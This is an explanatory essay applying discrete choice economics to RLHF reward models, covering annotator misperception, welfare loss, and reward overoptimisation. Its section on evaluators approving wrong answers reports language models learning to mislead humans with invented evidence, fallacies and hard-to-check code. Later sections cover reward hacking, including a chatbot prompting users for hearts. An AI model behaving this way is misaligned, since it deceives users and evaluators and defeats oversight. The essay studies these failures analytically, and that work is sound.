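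Expertise also doesn't settle how to weigh one good thing against another. A pharmacist can say whether ibuprofen is risky with a particular blood-pressure drug, but the choice between a one-line answer and a paragraph of warnings is partly a matter of taste, and pharmacists may like warnings more than their customers do. The developer could ask pharmacists to remove or correct the unsafe responses, then let a sample of users choose among the rest.

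## Perceived quality and actual quality

An attribute's actual level is the one the option really has, such as whether an answer is true. Its perceived level is what the person believes when choosing. In a choice experiment, the researcher states on the form that the bus takes 40 minutes and asks the commuter to accept that figure, so the two levels should be the same. In preference annotation, nobody tells the annotator whether an answer about ibuprofen is correct. A pharmacist can recognize an unsafe answer and remove it, but most annotators have to go by how the answer reads.

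### How a reward comes to value confidence

People can only choose by what they perceive, so a reward fitted to their choices values the perceived attribute. Suppose annotators care only about accuracy and give perceived accuracy a weight of 2. Their perception $\tilde a$ depends partly on the actual accuracy $a$ and partly on how confident the answer sounds, $c$:

$$\tilde a = 0.25\,a + 0.5\,c + \nu,$$

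where $\nu$ is random error. The utility gap between two answers is then

$$2\,\Delta\tilde a = 0.5\,\Delta a + 1\,\Delta c + 2\,\Delta\nu .$$

A reward model with features for accuracy and confidence will give confidence twice as much weight, although no annotator values confidence for its own sake. Leaving aside the random error, a wrong answer that is one unit less accurate and one unit more confident than the right answer wins 62% of comparisons. If annotators could see accuracy directly, the right answer would win 88%.

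A better network helps when the current one misses an attribute that annotators can see. But when annotators misjudge which answer is true, the network may already encode the correct answer, and a better one will only predict their mistakes more precisely.

The clicks also can't show why annotators reward confidence. Suppose people judge accuracy correctly but give it a weight of only 0.5, and give a confident tone a weight of 1 because they enjoy it. They would produce the same data as people whom the tone misleads about accuracy. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) makes the general point that misperception replaces people's true utilities with other, possibly wrong ones, so the researcher may be unable to identify the true distribution of preferences. The difference matters to a developer because a confident answer gives people who enjoy the tone something they want, but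 only misleads the others.

If confident answers are right more often, annotators can reasonably treat a confident tone as evidence that an answer is correct. But the reliability of that evidence depends on the mix of answers they have seen, and training a model to score well changes that mix.

### What people expect and what they get

Economists study this problem in products that disappoint their buyers, who choose by the attributes they expect but benefit from the ones they get. Train (2015), in *Welfare calculations in discrete choice models when anticipated and experienced attributes differ*, describes how to calculate consumers' benefit in such cases, for example to assess damages for false advertising. McFadden (2017), in *Foundations of Welfare Economics and Product Market Applications*, for which Train contributed many of the formulas, writes the benefit as the utility people anticipated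 plus a correction for the option they chose.

Let $V_j^d$ be the utility that people expect from option $j$, apart from the random term, and $V_j^e$ the utility they actually get. Under the logit, the average benefit from a choice set is, up to a constant,

$$W = \ln\sum_j e^{V_j^d} + \sum_j P_j\left(V_j^e - V_j^d\right),$$

where $P_j$ is the logit probability of choosing option $j$. It depends on the expected utilities, because people don't yet know the actual ones.

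The first term is the average utility people expect from the option they think is best. The second adds how much better or worse each option turns out than people expected, weighted by how often they choose it.

Suppose one answer about the medicine is confident and wrong, and the other is hesitant and right:

| Answer | Expected utility | Actual utility | Share who choose it | Share if they knew |
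|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and wrong | 2 | −1 | 73% | 5% |
| Hesitant and right | 1 | 2 | 27% | 95% |

The first term is $\ln(e^2+e^1) = 2.31$, and the correction is $0.73 \times (-3) + 0.27 \times 1 = -1.92$, so the average benefit is 0.39. If people knew the actual utilities, the average benefit would be $\ln(e^{-1}+e^2) = 2.05$, so their mistake lowers it by 1.66. A reward model fitted to these clicks would score the wrong answer 1 higher than the other answer, although its actual utility is 3 lower.

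An economist could convert the loss into money by dividing it by the coefficient on price, but annotation has no such coefficient. The loss can never be negative, because people who know the actual utilities could always make the same choices as before. *Discrete Choice under Congestion* (2026) finds that the loss is also never negative when people misjudge their chances of success with each option, and calls it a "pure behavioral deadweight loss".

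McFadden illustrates the method with an example by Train about video streaming. In each of 11 tasks, 260 respondents chose one of four services or none. On average, they would pay $2.71 a month to stop a service from sharing their personal and usage data, although Train's model estimated that about a third of people like such sharing because it brings them targeted offers. Train then supposed that one real service, picked arbitrarily, had shared data without telling anyone. Its subscribers would lose $3.81 a month on average. The loss exceeds $2.71 because the service attracts people who want new episodes quickly, and those people also tend to mind sharing more.

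The size of the loss depends on what the service should have done instead. If it should never have shared the data, every subscriber who dislikes sharing has lost something. If it only had to disclose the practice, the people who lost are the subscribers who would have gone elsewhere and the people who like sharing and would have joined. By the second standard, misjudging an answer in a comparison does harm only if the annotator would otherwise have chosen the other answer.

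Train could do this calculation because he knew both levels of the attribute, having decided what the service promised and what it did. A developer usually knows neither what the annotator believed nor what was true. The annotator also doesn't act on the answers, for example by taking the ibuprofen, and may never find out which of the chosen answers were wrong. Shoppers, by contrast, learn from products they buy repeatedly. In a British survey cited in *The welfare cost of imperfect consumer information* (Reimers, Riedl and Waldfogel, 2025), milk was the purchase people regretted least.

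McFadden accepts a version of the argument that people's choices should be respected for consumers who are fully informed and can insure themselves against bad luck. That argument doesn't give a developer reason to defer to the clicks of an annotator who can't tell which answer is right, and it applies even less to the user who later acts on the answer.

### Measuring the experience itself

Reimers and colleagues had unusual data on what happened after a purchase, namely how long 50,000 users of the video game platform Steam had played each of 100 games. They estimate that full information would raise consumer surplus, the benefit people get beyond what they pay, by about 125% of their current spending, while halving that spending. Nearly 40% of the gain would come from avoiding purchases that people regret, and the rest from games they would have enjoyed but overlooked.

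Annotation involves both kinds of loss, since an annotator who chooses a wrong answer also rejects a better one. The closest equivalent to playing time might be whether a user's program ran, or whether the user had to ask the same question again. Such data would be valuable for coding but would help less with medicine, where users who take bad advice seldom report back.

To get their estimates, Reimers and colleagues had to predict how long people would have played games they didn't own, and their main model treats an hour of play as equally valuable in every game. They supported this assumption with users' reviews, in which people were more likely to recommend against games that gave them little playing time for the money. A developer who used conversation length to measure value would need similar evidence, because a confusing answer can also keep a user talking.

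### When evaluators approve wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, directly measured the gap between perceived and actual correctness. They cite earlier studies which found that people approve flawed responses when they are assertive (Hosking and colleagues, 2023) or verbose (Kabir and colleagues, 2023). They also cite Singhal and colleagues (2023), who found that a model trained on a reward learned from StackExchange votes produced long answers of lower quality.

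In their own experiment, Wen and colleagues used tasks with known answers. In the first, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked and could run it on their own tests.

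The evaluators judged 250 questions per task, with outputs from before and after reinforcement learning. They didn't know which version had produced an output, and they earned more for correct verdicts. For the question-answering task, the researchers trained one model on a reward learned from people's judgments of similar arguments and another on a reward learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, as Arena was then called. Training barely improved correctness in any of the three cases, but it made the outputs more convincing:

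| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. According to their comments, the trained models defended wrong answers with selected or invented evidence and arguments with subtle fallacies. The programs became harder to read, and some incorrect programs passed every test an evaluator wrote.

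In the programming task, evaluators seem to have judged programs by whether they passed simple tests. In a pilot, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with whether the program was correct and 0.59 with whether it passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. Two evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other. Agreement between annotators is therefore weak evidence that they are right, because they may all be relying on the same visible sign.

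The study has limits as a guide to annotation today. The models had about seven billion parameters and are now old. The evaluators judged single outputs instead of choosing between two. For programming, the training reward was passing the two simplest tests, a stand-in for human judgment. Three minutes is also too short to read 5,000 tokens carefully. But the reward in the first row came from people who judged without a time limit, so giving annotators more time may not be enough.

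### Showing people the hidden number

If the problem is that nobody states the attribute, a developer might try printing it next to each option, as on the commuter's form. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried something close to this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). Participants learned a simple game in which a vehicle moves around a grid, gaining or losing points. They then saw pairs of short paths through the grid and said which showed better behavior.

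A researcher who fits a reward to such choices has to assume what people base them on. People might compare the total points earned along each path, called its partial return, or how far each path's decisions fall short of the best possible ones, called its regret. These two measures can rank paths differently. For example, a path that picks up a coin may earn more points at first than one that heads straight for the goal, even though the second is the better plan.

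The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. One group of 39 saw each path's partial return, another of 43 saw its regret, and a control group of 42 saw only the paths. Each person judged 35 to 50 pairs, and nobody was told to use the numbers. In both groups that saw a number, the corresponding model predicted people's choices significantly better than in the control group (p < 0.01). Rewards learned from these choices also generally led to near-optimal play more often.

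This is encouraging, but people followed whichever number they saw, partial returns or regrets, even though the choice of number did not change what the paths were worth to them. Showing people a number therefore corrects a misperception but also influences what they judge. If a developer printed an accuracy score beside each answer, annotators might weigh accuracy more heavily than they would as users, and they would probably follow the score even when it was wrong.

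Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the method untenable in practice because computing the numbers requires the reward that the developer is trying to learn. That objection is weaker for factual accuracy, because a developer can find out when Malaysia was formed without knowing how much users care about dates. The game also differs from annotation in what participants knew. They had already learned the scoring rules, so the display mainly saved them a calculation, whereas a layperson who reads about drug interactions lacks the facts.

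The researchers also tested two methods that don't need the hidden reward. In the first, they taught ten people to compute partial returns and ten to compute regrets. Each group's choices moved towards the model it had learned. When people learned the method in one game and applied it in another, only the training in partial returns carried over, perhaps because regret is tiring to calculate. In the original game, people trained on partial returns followed that model more closely, but the reward learned from their choices performed comparatively poorly.

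In the second, the researchers changed only the question, with nine people per group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect on agreement with regret. A developer can easily ask "Which answer is more accurate?" instead of "Which do you prefer?", but changing the question doesn't give annotators knowledge they lack.

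### Experts, tools and critiques

The main difficulty with expert annotators is cost. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, groups of three to five people with no time limit provided the correct answers, and the researchers consider such judgments too expensive for training at scale. Experts may also rely on tone when an answer falls outside their specialty, as a pharmacist might with a question about drug patents.

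Tools that let annotators check claims have a different weakness, because annotators choose what to check. The evaluators in the programming task could run the code, which is a strong way to check it, but their error rate still rose from 31% to 46%. They tested simple cases, and the errors were in other cases. A search engine has the same limitation for an annotator who checks only the claims that look doubtful.

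Developers can also have another language model write a critique of each answer, so that the annotator knows where to look. How much this helps depends on how often the answers are wrong. Suppose the critic flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If half of all answers are wrong, 89% of the flagged answers are wrong. If only 5% of all answers are wrong, just 30% of the flagged answers are, and an annotator who trusts every flag will reject more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones. The annotator should therefore check each flag, but the critique can also sound confident and be mistaken.

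### Separate labels for belief, truth and preference

A developer can measure annotators' perception instead of improving it. McFadden describes this approach for health insurance. People choose a policy according to what they expect their medical costs to be, so a researcher can use their choices, together with a model of how they treat risk, to infer the average cost they expect. The researcher can then compare this with records of actual costs to see how far off they are. Finally, the researcher can keep people's attitudes to risk the same, replace their expectations with the real figures, and calculate what the mistake costs them.

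For annotation, the developer would collect three labels for a sample of answers:

- The annotator's choice between two answers.
- The annotator's estimate of how accurate each answer is.
- An expert's verdict on the actual accuracy.

In the earlier example, regressing the annotators' estimates on the expert's verdicts and the answers' confidence would recover the coefficients of 0.25 and 0.5. Regressing choices on the estimates and confidence would give a weight of 2 on the estimates and zero on confidence. For annotators who simply enjoyed a confident tone, the weight on confidence would be positive even with their estimates held constant. The developer could therefore use the extra labels to tell apart two groups that are indistinguishable from clicks alone. The developer could then score answers with a weight of 2 on actual accuracy, which puts the right answer ahead by 2.

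The method relies on annotators reporting their beliefs honestly and accurately. An annotator who likes an answer may rate it as accurate for that reason, and a taste for confident answers would then look like a mistaken belief about their accuracy. McFadden warns that people's stated probabilities have known biases and are hard to verify. Computing the corrected score also requires the actual accuracy of every answer, including new ones that no expert has seen, so the developer would have to train a second model to predict the experts' verdicts.

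The simpler approach of having experts remove bad answers before users choose works well when an answer is either right or wrong, as in arithmetic, but a long report is rarely entirely right or entirely wrong. If a report makes 20 independent claims and each has a 98% chance of being true, the report has only a 67% chance of being free of errors. Discarding the other third would waste a lot of good work, so someone has to decide how much each error matters, which is partly a question of preference.

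### Commuters who don't believe the timetable

Respondents in choice experiments don't always accept the attribute values on the form either. A commuter who has waited for many late buses may read "30 minutes" and think of 40. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* points out that misperception is a concern in any experiment that requires real thought from its subjects. So the contrast between stated and perceived attributes is less clear than the form suggests.

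The consequences are easier to deal with, though. Suppose commuters expect every trip to take 1.3 times as long as stated, and give each expected minute a weight of −0.1. The researcher will estimate a weight of −0.13 per stated minute and a value of 26 cents per minute instead of 20. If commuters instead add ten minutes to every bus trip, the difference goes into the constant for the car, and the estimated value of a minute is still 20 cents.

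The figure of 26 cents is still correct for predicting how these commuters will respond to a new published timetable, which they will disbelieve in the same way. It is too high only for valuing minutes that the city actually saves them. The researcher can also ask respondents how long they think each trip would take and use those answers in the model.

Because the researcher designs the form to vary minutes and fare separately, doubts about the timetable distort the weight on minutes but normally not the weight on fare. An exception is when a commuter trusts an expensive bus to be on time, which distorts the fare weight too. In annotation, outputs have no stated accuracy, so the error affects the weight on whatever annotators use as a sign of accuracy, such as a confident tone, length or a neat list of sources, and the reward model learns to value those signs.

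## Predicting welfare and optimising against a learned reward

The harm from an error in a choice model depends on how people use the model. A city might use one to predict how much its commuters would value a faster bus. A developer uses a reward model to decide what a language model should write, and training then searches for the responses that score highest, including those that score highly by mistake.

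### What a faster bus is worth

Willingness to pay is the amount of money that would offset a change in an attribute. With weights of −0.1 per minute and −0.5 per euro, a commuter who always takes the bus would pay €2 to shorten the trip by ten minutes.

Suppose the bus takes 30 minutes and costs €2, while the car takes 20 minutes and costs €4. Both have a utility of −4, so half of commuters choose each. The city wants to know how much commuters would pay to cut the bus trip to 20 minutes. The average commuter would pay less than a bus rider would, because some commuters drive. Economists measure the average value as the change in consumer surplus. Small and Rosen (1981), in *Applied Welfare Economics with Discrete Choice Models*, adapted standard welfare economics to choices between separate options, rather than between amounts of one good.

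Each commuter takes the option with the highest total utility, so the researcher needs the average of that maximum. The maximum is below a value $c$ only if every option's utility is below $c$. With extreme-value errors, the probability of this is

$$\prod_j \exp\!\left(-e^{-(c-V_j)}\right) = \exp\!\left(-e^{-(c-L)}\right), \qquad L = \ln\sum_j e^{V_j}.$$

The maximum therefore has the same distribution as a single error, shifted up by $L$, which economists call the log-sum. Its average is $L$ plus a constant. Dividing by the utility of a euro, here 0.5, converts it into money. The lecture slides *Discrete Choice Modeling* give the same formula for consumer surplus, with an unknown constant that cancels when we subtract the surplus before the change from the surplus after it:

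$$\frac{\ln(e^{-3}+e^{-4}) - \ln(e^{-4}+e^{-4})}{0.5} = \frac{-2.687+3.307}{0.5} \approx €1.24 \text{ per trip}.$$

A rough check supports this figure. If nobody changed their choice, half of commuters would gain €2 each, an average of €1 across all commuters. But the bus's share rises to 73%, and if all those riders gained the full €2, the average would be €1.46. People who switch from the car gain between zero and €2, so the average gain must lie between €1 and €1.46.

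If tastes differ, the researcher does the calculation for each type of person. The faster bus is worth €2.00 to the hurried commuters in the earlier example and €0.68 to the thrifty ones, so the average is €1.34 if the two groups are equally large. Euros give these values a common unit, which annotators' utilities lack, but averaging them assumes that a euro matters equally to rich and poor people.

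The calculation requires that price be one of the attributes and that a euro be worth about the same to a person before and after the change. The change should also lie within the design range, meaning the attribute levels and combinations that the experiment covers. In the commuter survey, the bus never took less than 30 minutes, so a 20-minute bus is just outside the range. Some car trips took 20 minutes, so the €1.24 figure depends on a minute mattering as much on the bus as in the car. It would be better for the city to include a 20-minute bus in the survey.

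### A score without a price

One can also compute a log-sum from a reward model's scores, but there is no price coefficient to divide it by. If one response scores 1.5 higher than another, the model predicts that it will win 82% of comparisons between them, but that difference could be worth a cent to users or a hundred euros. Standard annotation data include no measured drawback that could serve as a unit, though a developer could add one, such as a delay before one of the responses appears. If each second of waiting lowered utility by 0.05, the difference of 1.5 would be worth 30 seconds.

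Lambert argues that RLHF wrongly treats costs, rewards and preferences as interchangeable. Costs come from control engineering, where they are physical and measurable. Preferences are unstable, depend on context and may not reduce to one number. Developers also train a reward model to predict which response people choose, but use it for a different task, improving a language model. Lambert therefore calls the reward model's accuracy on comparisons "a proxy for a proxy".

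The log-sum also appears in the training itself. The developer maximises the expected reward minus $\tau$ times the divergence from the starting model. By a classical result that Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, restate, the highest achievable value is

$$\tau \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\!\left[e^{r/\tau}\right],$$

which is a log-sum over responses, weighted by how often the starting model writes them. For the bus, the log-sum measures a benefit because commuters choose for themselves and know about the rain and the heavy bag. In training, an algorithm chooses by score, so the formula shows only how high a score it can reach after paying the penalty.

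### The best of 100 responses

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model generates $n$ responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus an error, and that quality and error are independent standard normal variables.

The largest of 100 standard normal draws is 2.51 on average. The scores have a variance of 2, so the highest score averages $2.51 \times \sqrt2 = 3.55$. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show how to divide such a score. With zero means, the expected quality of a response with score $s$ is

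$$s \times \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{error})} .$$

Here the fraction is one half, so the chosen response has an expected quality of 1.77 and an expected error of 1.77. The errors of all 100 responses average zero, but choosing by score favors responses with large positive errors. A city that estimates the value of a single timetable avoids this problem, because its estimate is as likely to be too low as too high.

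Even so, the search raises expected quality from zero for a response picked at random to 2.72 for the highest-scoring of 10,000. With errors of this kind, the reward model predicts twice the actual improvement, but searching more responses always raises expected quality.

### When extreme errors are common

The result changes if very large errors are more common. Suppose the error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$, for any $x$ above 1. One response in 10,000 then has an error above 100, while the best true quality among 10,000 responses is still about 3.9. The highest-scoring response is therefore nearly always one with a very large error, and its quality is close to average. Its expected quality is about 0.3 when chosen from 100 responses and 0.03 when chosen from 10,000.

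Such errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that as the required score rises, the expected quality of the responses that reach it can then return to the average, which removes the whole gain from selection. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

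A penalty on divergence from the starting model may not help. In the example, one response in a million has an error above 1,000. If training makes the model write such responses once in 1,000 answers, the average score rises by about 1 or more, but the divergence is only 0.006. With errors above 10,000, the same gain requires a divergence of only 0.0008. The other answers stay the same, so users get no benefit. With normally distributed errors, raising the average score by 1 would require a divergence of at least 0.25, and half of the increase would be real quality.

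Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes true quality grow without limit. They examined two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. They searched for strings with unusually high scores and found some, but the language model was so unlikely to write them that producing such strings 1% of the time would require a divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. But the models are now old, and the researchers doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

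### How quality can rise and then fall

Quality can also fall without heavy tails, if the reward model overrates one rare kind of response. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* gives an example with three responses. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and a spurious feature has values of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The reward weights acceptability by 0.6 and the spurious feature by 0.4. The resulting scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the least acceptable response scores highest.

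Suppose the starting model writes the three responses 60%, 39% and 1% of the time. The formula for the ideal trained model then gives:

| Price of moving, $\tau$ | Share of the worst response | Average score | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1% | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 0.03 | 3% | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 11% | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| 0.002 | 99.7% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

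At first, training mainly replaces the second response with the first, which is an improvement. Later it replaces the first with the third. The score rises throughout, so we can't use it to tell when to stop training.

Gao and colleagues measured curves of this shape in 2022. People's judgments were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so a reward model with six billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which the researchers used to train and check smaller reward models. They then optimised language models against the smaller models and scored the results with the large one. Writing $d$ for the square root of the divergence, they found that the large model's score followed

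$$d(\alpha - \beta d) \;\text{ for best-of-n}, \qquad d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)\;\text{ for reinforcement learning}.$$

Both curves rise and then fall. The researchers chose the first formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and more data also generally helped.

They attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the range of the training data. Their example is length, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose an answer of $\ell$ hundred words is worth $4\ell - \tfrac12\ell^2$, which peaks at 400 words. If annotators see only answers of 100 to 300 words, the longer answer is always better, and a straight line through the two ends of that range rises by 2 per hundred words. At 1,000 words the line predicts a value of 21.5, while the true value is −10. A neural network needn't fit a straight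 line, but the data include no answers long enough to show where the value starts to fall.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 as the judge. But an imperfect reward doesn't always produce a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward can be too high by the same amount for every response and still rank them perfectly.

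### Measurements with current models and real users

Recent experiments still find the rise and fall. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions. One language model scored its answers against lists of criteria during training, and a stronger model checked its progress on a separate benchmark. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same answers climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. This pattern could arise if a judge's errors change with the answers, but not if the judge is always too strict by the same amount. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar peak and lasting decline for an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward.

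How far a developer can safely go depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, in a model with normally distributed quality, the gain from $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$ can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality and $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The useful divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gain closely followed the square root of $\ln M$. A reward model with 70 billion parameters acted as the judge, and the researchers say that the law still needs testing with people.

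Choi and colleagues used human ratings of existing texts such as summaries and translations. They used the ratings of some texts to predict how the average human-rated quality of the others would change if high-scoring texts became more common among them. Their predictions were more accurate than simpler ones, but they tested divergences from the original distribution only up to 0.10. Choosing the better of two responses gives a divergence of 0.19, and choosing the best of 100 gives 3.6. The study therefore supports gentle optimisation but can't show where quality starts to fall.

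The best evidence from real users comes from Meta. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when users would react to a response with a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot that developers had not directly optimised for hearts, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts. They then optimised two new versions against the reward model. In a live test, hearts rose by 9.7% in the version that gave this reward a small weight and by 28% in the version that gave it a larger one.

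So optimising against the reward model continued to increase the behaviour it predicted. But the optimised chatbots also became more bubbly and scored lower on helpfulness and safety, and strong optimisation could produce repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Hearts were a useful sign of satisfaction before training but became less reliable once the model learned to prompt for them.

### Penalties, ensembles and fresh annotation

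The usual protection is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the example with three responses, a $\tau$ of 0.03 gives a better result than no training or very strong training. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early. At any given divergence, it didn't measurably improve the large model's score. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Either way, the developer needs judgments from outside the reward model to find the right stopping point.

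Another approach is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models but takes more compute than a single model. If four models have independent errors, averaging their scores cuts the error variance from 1 to 0.25 and raises the expected quality of the highest-scoring of 100 responses from 1.77 to 2.24. But models trained on the same judgments tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the expected quality rises only to 1.84. An ensemble can't correct an error that every member shares, such as a preference for confident answers learned from misled annotators. This fits the conclusion in the title of a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

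Yang and colleagues get some of the same benefit with fewer resources by dropping a random part of the criteria at each training step, so that no single criterion always earns a reward. Dropping about half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions, but the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead treats the reward model as an uncertain objective and applies methods from robust optimisation.

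Fresh annotation deals most directly with responses outside the original range. Once training has pushed answers to 500 words, annotators can compare them with answers of 300 words and show that longer is no longer better. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit from their formula. If the developer covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final score rises by

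$$\beta\, d \ln k .$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. This result is calculated, not measured in an experiment. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that Wolf and colleagues found that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach in use. Meta produced 15 generations of a model for social chat, collecting new conversations and judgments between them. In week-long live tests, seven of the eight generations released after launch increased use of the product. Meta also checks candidates with its reward models before release, so the one failure suggests that such checks can't replace live tests. Meta had no comparison model trained without fresh annotation, so the results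 don't show how much the new data helped. The tests also measured engagement, which isn't the same as benefit to users.

### Companies that optimise products

Marketers also optimise against estimated utilities. A company can run a choice experiment on phones, estimate what each feature is worth to customers and design the phone with the highest predicted demand. One could therefore object that training on a reward model is ordinary product design.

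The objection is correct about selection. Suppose a product has six attributes with four levels each, which allows 4,096 designs. If the true value of each level and the error in its estimate are independent standard normals, the highest estimate among an attribute's four levels is 1.46 on average. The product that combines the highest-estimated level of each attribute therefore has an expected total of 8.7. On average, half of that total is error, the same share as for the best of 100 responses.

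This error is easier to control in a choice experiment because the 4,096 designs depend on only 24 estimates, and respondents have judged every level many times. With 100 times as many answers, the error variance would fall to 0.01, and error would make up only about 1% of the winner's predicted value. More annotation also reduces random error in a reward model, but training can still lead the language model to produce kinds of text that no annotator has judged.

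A company that surveyed people about batteries lasting one to three days and then designed a phone around a 30-day battery would have the same problem as the developer. Even if the company stays within the surveyed range of each attribute, the winning phone may combine levels that no respondent saw together, and people may dislike the combination. The company can check this by showing the finished design to new respondents before it builds anything.

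A penalty on divergence is a poor substitute for a design range, because it limits how often the model writes unusual responses but not how unusual they are. The developer can set such a range for a few choices, such as default answer length or the number of warnings, by having annotators judge every level and then choosing among those levels. This wouldn't work for training as a whole, because nobody can list in advance the attributes of a good answer to every question.
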